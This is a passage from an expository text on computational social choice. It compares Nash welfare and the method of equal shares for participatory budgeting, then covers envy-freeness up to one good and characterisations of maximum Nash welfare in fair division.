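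A city could use this result for grants to clubs or charities, but it is less helpful for a bridge, which must be funded in full or not at all. The difficulty returns for such projects, and the weighted version of Nash welfare that Goel and colleagues proposed in 2026 applies to committees, where every place costs the same.

### The method of equal shares

The main alternative to Nash welfare for budgets is the method of equal shares, formerly called Rule X, which treats each group's share of the budget as money the group can spend. It began as a committee rule in *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism*, and Peters and colleagues extended it to different costs and scored ballots. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) describes it as a simulation in which voters form coalitions to buy projects. The method works in four steps.

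1. Divide the budget equally among the voters.
2. For each project not yet bought, ask the voters who value it to pay in proportion to their utility for it. A voter who has too little left pays everything they have. Find the lowest price per unit of utility that covers the cost.
3. Buy the project with the lowest such price, and subtract the payments.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until no remaining project is affordable to the voters who value it.

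In the bench example, every voter starts with $1,000. A bench costs its one supporter $100, and a large project costs each of its 99 supporters about $101. The method therefore buys the ten benches first, which uses up their supporter's money. The other 99 voters then buy nine large projects and have $9,000 left between them, too little for the tenth.

The method selects two Leftside projects and the Rightside project in Twotown, and the three Leftside projects in Onetown. It reaches the proportional result in both towns because it accounts for prices.

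Peters and colleagues prove that the method satisfies extended justified representation with approval ballots, even when costs differ. If all members of a group approve the same set of projects and their share of the budget would pay for it, at least one member gets as many approved projects as the set contains. If the members split the cost of that set equally, each would pay no more than their share. Since the method always buys the best value first, members pay no more per project than they would under that split until one of them runs out of money, and by then that member has enough projects. When utilities are finer than approvals, the guarantee may fall short by one project.

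The method also approximates the scaled-budget core, up to a factor that grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest utility a voter could get. This is a weak guarantee for most cities. If nobody can get more than ten approved projects, the factor is about 12, and a voter with one approved project already has more than a twelfth of that maximum.

The method's best-known weakness is that it leaves money unspent. According to *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024), it spends only 45 per cent of the budget on average in real elections, and Rey and Maly note that it nearly always needs a second rule to complete the result. A common choice is to pretend that each voter has one more unit of money, run the method again, and repeat until the result would exceed the real budget. This doesn't help in Onetown, because the total would exceed $90,000 once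 Rightside could afford its project. Rightside still gets nothing, and $30,000 remains unspent.

The method of equal shares can also waste money in a way that the Nash product never does. Peters and colleagues describe 100 voters with a budget of $200. All of them approve a project that costs $200, and one of them also approves a project that costs $1. They use the example against an older rule by the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén, which funds only the $1 project. The method of equal shares does the same if every approved project counts as 1. It funds the $1 project first because that project costs its supporter $1, while the large one would cost each voter $2. The voters are then $1 short of funding the large project. Choosing the large project instead would make 99 voters better off and leave the other equally well off, and all versions of Nash welfare choose it.

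The method can protect a minority at a large loss in total utility. The ten benches cost only $1,000, but buying them means that 99 people lose a $10,000 project. *Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares* (2025) gives lower bounds on the total utility that the method achieves, which depend on the smallest and largest project costs. It also shows that no proportional rule can guarantee substantially more, so the loss comes from requiring proportionality.

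Some evidence suggests that proportionality matters in practice. Peters and colleagues examined 366 elections in Polish cities, which had funded projects in order from most votes to fewest. In at least 59 of them, or 16 per cent, the result violated extended justified representation. In most of these cases, a group could have afforded a project that all its members approved, but none of the projects its members approved were funded.

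Peters and colleagues also tested a version of PAV that adds one project at a time. They looked at how evenly money and utility were spread over districts and voters, and found this version's results highly disproportional compared with those of equal shares. PAV did well in tests by Ebadian and colleagues, but those tests measured the harm ratio and covered only elections with fewer than 15 projects.

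### Measuring utility in money

A natural way to include prices in the Nash product is to set a voter's utility for each approved project equal to its cost. In 2019, voters in the 16th arrondissement of Paris funded a sports facility for €560,000 and materials for a school's board game for €3,000. Peters and colleagues point out that the facility got 775 votes and the board game 670. The ballots probably did not record how much people valued the facility, since counting both projects as 1 would make the game an astonishing bargain.

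Counting projects' costs in the utilities removes the problem with the 100 million small projects. Each large project is then worth a million to everybody, and the single voter could not get more from her share by buying small projects. But a voter's total utility is now in the thousands or millions, so the added one becomes negligible.

Suppose a city has $100,000 for projects that cost $10,000 each. A majority wants ten of them, and a united minority wants a different one. In proportion to its size, the minority deserves its project if it has 10 per cent of the voters. If each approved project counts as 1 and one is added to every voter's utility, maximizing the product funds the minority's project when the minority has more than 12.1 per cent of the voters. If utility is instead the dollars spent on projects a voter approves, 1.1 per cent is enough. Funding the project raises the logarithm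 of each minority voter's term in the product by 9.2 and lowers that of each majority voter by only 0.105. This is close to the result of the plain product, which would fund the project for a single voter.

In Onetown, the rule now favours the Rightside project by a much larger margin, so counting money does not make it follow each group's share of the budget.

The result again depends on the currency unit. Scaling each voter's utilities so that their favourite project has utility 1 removes that dependence, but approving an expensive project then weakens the voter's support for cheap ones, as in the stadium example.

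The method of equal shares also changes when utility is measured in money. Peters and colleagues find that it then favours expensive projects and gives results closer to those of funding projects by votes. In the example with 100 voters and $200, the method correctly buys the large project first.

### Finding the best set

An organiser who is happy to use the product may still be unable to find the set that maximises it. Fluschnik and colleagues prove that finding this set, with one added to each voter's utility, is NP-hard even for a single voter. With one voter, maximising 1 + u is the same as maximising u, so this is again a knapsack problem, which is hard only when the numbers are very large.

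With two voters, the problem is NP-hard even if all items cost the same. The proof reduces from the problem of deciding whether exactly k numbers in a list add up to half of the list's total. Each number becomes an item. The first voter's utility for it is a large constant plus the number, and the second voter's is another constant minus the number. The two voters' utilities then have the same sum for any k items, so their product is largest when they are equal. With suitable constants, they are equal exactly when the k numbers add up to half of the total. The proof again needs the numbers to be large.

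For a small, fixed number of voters and modest scores, an exact method keeps a table of the cheapest set for each combination of the voters' utility sums. With three voters and sums up to 100, the table has about a million entries, but with ten voters it has about 10²⁰. Fluschnik and colleagues show that there is probably no method whose running time grows much more slowly with the number of voters, even when all items cost the same and scores are small. With an unlimited number of voters, the problem is NP-hard even when all items cost the same and all utilities are 0 or 1.

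An approximation is easier to find. An item adds less to the sum of logarithms the more items a set already contains. For functions like this, a known algorithm starts from small affordable sets and keeps adding the item with the largest gain per unit of money. Fluschnik and colleagues use it to guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the largest sum of logarithms.

That percentage applies to the logarithm of the product, so the guarantee for the product itself is much weaker. If 1,000 voters could have four items each, the best product is 5¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁹⁹. Reaching 63 per cent of its logarithm guarantees a product of only about 10⁴⁴², which is smaller by a factor of 10²⁵⁷. For a single voter whose utility is measured in dollars, 63 per cent of the logarithm of $10,000 corresponds to about $337.

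It does even less to ensure fairness. In the example with costs of 3, 2 and 1, funding only the projects of the first and third groups gives two thirds of the largest possible sum of logarithms. This passes the test, although 200 voters get nothing and enough money remains to fund their project.

A better algorithm would help only to a limited extent, because when projects have different costs, even the exact optimum can be far outside the approximate core. The method of equal shares, by contrast, can be run exactly in polynomial time, so it keeps its guarantees.

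## When each item goes to one person

When a family divides an inheritance, each item goes to one person. This is a special case of issue-by-issue decisions, but here people receive different bundles, so they can envy each other. Researchers have used envy to work out exactly which offsets and normalisations are safe. From here on, the items are goods, and each good benefits only its owner.

### Envy up to one good

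If two people both want the only painting, one of them will envy the other. The usual standard is therefore envy-freeness up to one good (EF1). Under EF1, a person may prefer someone else's bundle to her own, as long as removing a single good from that bundle would end her envy.

When two people take turns picking goods, the result always meets this standard. The person who picks second may envy the other's first pick, but after that pick she goes first in every round. But taking turns can leave both people worse off than they need to be, as it can with shared decisions.

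Maximising the sum of utilities, or the smallest utility, can violate EF1. Eckart and colleagues imagine two people and ten goods, each worth 1 to the first person and a billion to the second. Maximising the sum gives all ten goods to the second person. Maximising the smallest utility gives nine goods to the first person and one to the second. Maximising the product gives five to each.

Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the division with the largest product is always Pareto optimal and EF1. To see why it is EF1, assume that everybody gets something, and suppose that Alice would still prefer Bob's bundle to her own after any one good was removed from his. Let a be the value to Alice of her own bundle, and b the value to her of Bob's. Among the goods in Bob's bundle that Alice values, take the one with the lowest ratio of Bob's value to hers, and let g be its value to Alice. This good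 makes up at most a fraction g/b of Bob's utility, because it makes up exactly g/b of the bundle's value to Alice and no other good she values in the bundle has a lower ratio.

Now move the good to Alice. Her utility grows by a factor of 1 + g/a, and Bob keeps at least a fraction 1 − g/b of his. The product therefore changes by a factor of at least

(1 + g/a)(1 − g/b) = 1 + g(b − a − g)/(ab).

Alice would still envy Bob without this good, so b − g is larger than a and the factor is above 1. That is impossible if the product was already at its maximum.

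If there are too few goods for everyone to get something, the product is always zero, so the rule first finds the largest group whose members can all get something, then maximizes the product within that group. The result still satisfies EF1. If someone left out envied Bob by more than one good, they could take a good from him and still leave him with something, so the group would not have been the largest possible. The theorem requires additive utilities; if a second lamp is worth less than the first, the largest product can violate EF1.

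The result soon had a practical use on Spliddit, a free website where people could divide goods by spreading 1,000 points over them. One user complained that when three people each gave 200 points to each of five goods, one person received three goods and the others one each. The website's method was meant to give everyone their maximin share, which is the most a person could guarantee themselves by dividing the goods into as many bundles as there are people and taking the worst bundle. Here that share was one good, so the allocation met the standard. Maximizing the product of utilities instead gives two people two goods each and the third person one, and Spliddit adopted this method in May 2016.

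Caragiannis and colleagues show that, with three people, maximising the product also guarantees each of them at least half of their maximin share. In more than 95 per cent of 1,281 real divisions from the website, everyone would have received the full share. In the rest, everyone would have received at least three quarters of it.

### Why the logarithm is the only function that works

Many rules satisfy EF1 and Pareto optimality, because a rule can pick a suitable division separately for each case. In *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods*, Suksompong (2022) showed that among rules that maximise f(u₁) + f(u₂) + ... + f(uₙ) for some increasing function f, only those that use the logarithm satisfy both properties. These rules maximise the product of the utilities.

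The proof needs only two people and 2k + 1 goods. One good is worth nothing to Alice and slightly less than z to Bob, so Bob gets it. Each of the other 2k goods is worth y to Alice and z to Bob. EF1 then requires each person to get exactly k of these. If Alice got fewer, she would envy Bob even with one of his goods removed. If she got more, Bob would envy her even with one of hers removed, because his extra good is worth slightly less than z to him.

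The rule must therefore never gain by moving one more good to Alice. If we let the value of Bob's extra good approach z, this means that

f((k + 1)y) − f(ky) ≤ f((k + 1)z) − f(kz).

Since y and z can be any positive numbers, the inequality also holds with the two exchanged, so both sides must be equal. Going from k goods to k + 1 then counts the same, whatever a good is worth. Earlier, this property followed from assuming scale invariance and led to the logarithm. Here it follows from a fairness requirement, so a critic can no longer simply reject scale invariance as an assumption.

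*Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Yuen and Suksompong, 2023) extends the result to rules that maximise any function of the utilities, whether or not it is a sum. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) shows that, however large a fixed number k we choose, no other continuous and strictly increasing function always limits envy to k goods, or even always brings everyone within k goods of their proportional share.

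The proof turns the ratio inequality for divisible budgets into a requirement. Suppose n people divide nL goods, and each person values all the goods equally, at xᵢ/L for person i. A rule that keeps everyone within k goods of their share must give each person at least L − k goods. When L is very large, person i's utility is then close to xᵢ. The rule must therefore rank the utilities x₁ to xₙ at least as high as any others that a different division could produce, which in the limit are all those with

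y₁/x₁ + y₂/x₂ + ... + yₙ/xₙ = n.

Raising one person's utility by a tiny percentage and lowering another's by the same percentage keeps this sum at n, so it cannot improve the rule's score. Repeating this step many times multiplies one utility by some number T and divides the other by T. Reversing the steps cannot improve the score either, so the score must be the same at both ends and can depend only on the product of the utilities.

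Allocating goods to individual owners is a special case of making shared decisions, so this also has consequences for shared decisions. Conitzer and colleagues proved that maximising the product of utilities guarantees proportionality up to one issue. Maximising any essentially different function of the utilities cannot guarantee this, or even proportionality up to a hundred issues.

### Two goods and an offset

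Adding a constant ℓ to each person's utility u replaces ln u with ln(ℓ + u), so the rule must violate EF1 in some cases. This can happen with only two goods. Suppose Alice and Bob each value the two goods equally, but Bob reports larger utilities. EF1 requires that each person get one good.

| Value of each good (Alice, Bob) | Offset | Product with one good each | Product with both to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
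| 1, 3 | 1 | 2 × 4 = **8** | 1 × 7 = 7 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 2 × 8 = **16** |
| 0.1, 1 | 1 | 1.1 × 2 = 2.2 | 1 × 3 = **3** |

If a good is worth v to Alice and w to Bob, an offset of ℓ is like starting Alice with ℓ/v imaginary goods and Bob with ℓ/w. The rule then evens out their totals, counting the imaginary goods. Each person gets one good if Alice's head start, ℓ/v − ℓ/w, is below 1. The head start is 2/3 in the first row, 4/3 in the second and 9 in the third.

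When there are more goods, Bob gets more of them than Alice does, and the difference is about the size of her head start. For example, suppose they divide 21 goods, each worth 0.1 to Alice and 1 to Bob. Adding one to each person's utility gives Alice 6 goods and Bob 15. If each good were worth 0.01 to Alice, her head start would be 99 goods, and smaller values would make it larger still, so no fixed allowance for envy is large enough for every case.

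The formula also explains which offsets are safe for which kinds of ballot. Celine and colleagues worked this out in *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* for cases where everyone can receive something.

| Utilities | Offsets that always give EF1 |
|---|---|
| Only 0 or 1 | Any |
| Whole numbers, with each person valuing all goods equally | 0 to 1 |
| Whole numbers, with only two different values on all the ballots | 0 to 1 |
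| Any whole numbers | 0 to 1 |
| Any numbers, with equal totals | Only 0 |

When all utilities are 0 or 1, people who want the same good value it equally, so none has an advantage over the others. Any function with diminishing returns, including the square root, then gives EF1. The offset can still cause problems for approval ballots on shared items, as in the example with 80 and 20 voters, because the choice there is between pleasing a large group and a small one. That trade-off doesn't arise when each good goes to one person, because it pleases only its owner.

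When v and w are whole numbers, 1/v − 1/w is always below 1, so an offset of at most 1 cannot give anyone an advantage as large as a whole good. An offset above 1 fails when v is 1 and w is large enough.

For whole numbers in general, we can reuse the proof for the plain product. With an offset of ℓ, moving the chosen good from Bob to Alice raises the smoothed product if b is larger than a + g + ℓ. If Alice envies Bob by more than one good and all values are whole numbers, b is at least a + g + 1, so the condition holds for any offset below 1. An offset of exactly 1 also works, because it makes Bob's loss slightly smaller in proportion.

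The safe offset is therefore one step on the scale that people use. If they may write tenths, it is 0.1.

Celine and colleagues could not fully characterise the functions that guarantee EF1 for all whole-number utilities. The harmonic numbers used in PAV guarantee it, but square roots do not. For example, if two goods are worth 1 each to Alice and 6 each to Bob, giving both to Bob yields √12, or about 3.46, while splitting them yields 1 + √6, or about 3.45. The square-root rule therefore gives Bob both goods, which violates EF1. Any function that works must resemble the logarithm in that the gain from u to u + 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/u.

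When utilities are whole numbers, the plain product and the product with one added both satisfy EF1, so EF1 is not a reason to choose either. In the earlier example with ten people and ten goods, maximizing the plain product rules out a division that leaves one person with nothing but greatly benefits eight others. With one added to each utility, that division scores about 1.2 billion, while the division chosen by the plain product scores 5,632. Adding any number above about 2 × 10⁻⁸ is enough to change which division is chosen.

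The person with nothing has no complaint under EF1 because nobody else holds more than one good that this person values. Guaranteeing that everybody gets at least something requires a stronger standard.

### Equal totals

Celine and colleagues show that when we add a constant, giving everyone the same total to spread over the goods doesn't remove the problem with units, even for two people. Their example has nine goods, and the values below give each person a total of 1.

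| | Goods 1 to 5, each | Goods 6 to 8, each | Good 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Bob | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Alice gets the last four goods, worth 0.40 to her, because Bob has no use for them. Maximizing the plain product of utilities also gives her one of the first five, since 0.52 × 0.80 = 0.416 is more than 0.40 × 1 = 0.40. With one added to each utility, Bob keeps all five, since 1.40 × 2 = 2.80 is more than 1.52 × 1.80 = 2.74. This second allocation violates EF1 because Alice values Bob's bundle at 0.48 even without one good, which is more than the 0.40 she gets from her own.

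For two people with utilities u₁ and u₂, the smoothed product equals

u₁u₂ + ℓ(u₁ + u₂) + ℓ²,

so the offset rewards a larger sum of utilities. Letting Bob keep all five goods gives a sum of 1.40, compared with 1.32 if Alice gets one of them.

With these numbers, a violation occurs only if the offset is above 0.2, but every positive offset fails in some case. Celine and colleagues show this by shrinking all the values together. We can also keep the totals at 1 and raise the combined value of Alice's last four goods to just below 4/9, lowering the others to match. For an offset of 0.001, those four goods would have to be worth between 0.4442 and 0.4444 to her.

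Adding one point is safe on a ballot like Spliddit's because nobody can write such a value in whole points out of 1,000. Rescaling those points to total 1 and then adding one is the same as adding 1,000 points on the original scale.

Equal totals work better with a different family of rules. The p-mean of n utilities is

((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + ... + uₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

The p-mean of people's utilities is the ordinary average when p is 1, and it approaches the smallest utility as p goes to minus infinity. At p = 0 it is defined as the limit, which ranks outcomes the same way as the product. Eckart and colleagues prove that for two people whose utilities for all the goods add up to the same total, maximising the p-mean gives EF1 for every p of zero or less. This is consistent with the uniqueness of the product because the rule also uses each person's total for all the goods, which is not part of anyone's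 utility from the chosen division.

The proof compares both the product and the smaller utility. If Alice envies Bob by more than one good, she has less than half of her total. If Bob also had at most half of his, they could swap bundles and neither would lose. So Bob has more than half, and moving a suitable good to Alice raises the product. If this leaves Bob with less than Alice had before, they swap bundles after the move. Either way, the product rises and the smaller utility doesn't fall. Such a change raises every p-mean with p at or below zero. It need not raise the smoothed product, because the sum of the utilities may fall, as in the example with nine goods.

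For p above zero, scaling everyone's values to the same total doesn't help, even with two people. With three or more people, every p below zero fails too. Suppose Alice values seven goods at 1/7 each, Bob values the seventh at 0.94 and the other six at 0.01 each, and Carol values only the seventh. Carol has to get the seventh good, since she would otherwise have nothing, so Alice and Bob divide the other six.

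| Rule | Alice's goods | Bob's goods |
|---|---|---|
| Largest p-mean with p = −1 | 1 | 5 |
| Largest product | 3 | 3 |
| Largest product with one added | 6 | 0 |

Under the p-mean, Alice has 1/7 of her total, and one more good would bring her only to 2/7, short of her proportional share of 1/3. Under the product with one added, Bob gets nothing, although he would like all six of Alice's goods. Both rules fail because, as in the stadium example, a good that Bob cannot have makes the other six look nearly worthless on his scale. The p-mean overcompensates for his low utility, while the product with one added hardly counts it.

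Celine and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that with three or more people and equal totals, the logarithm is again the only function whose sum always gives EF1. They take a two-person case where another function fails, and add a valuable good and a person who wants only that good. They then adjust how much the original two value the new good, which makes everyone's totals equal without changing how the other goods are divided.

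Equal totals give stronger guarantees when the rule doesn't have to maximise a formula over whole goods. Eckart and colleagues show that with divisible goods, every p of zero or less gives each person at least a proportional share, for any number of people. Suitable rounding to whole goods then leaves everybody within one good of that share.

Scaling utilities so that each person's favourite good is worth 1 limits what groups can object to in the core, but it doesn't guarantee EF1 when we add one to each person's utility either. Suppose the example with 21 goods also includes a vase worth 1 to Alice, Bob and Carol, and Carol wants nothing else. Everyone's favourite good is then worth 1. Carol gets the vase, but Alice still gets 6 of the other goods and Bob gets 15.
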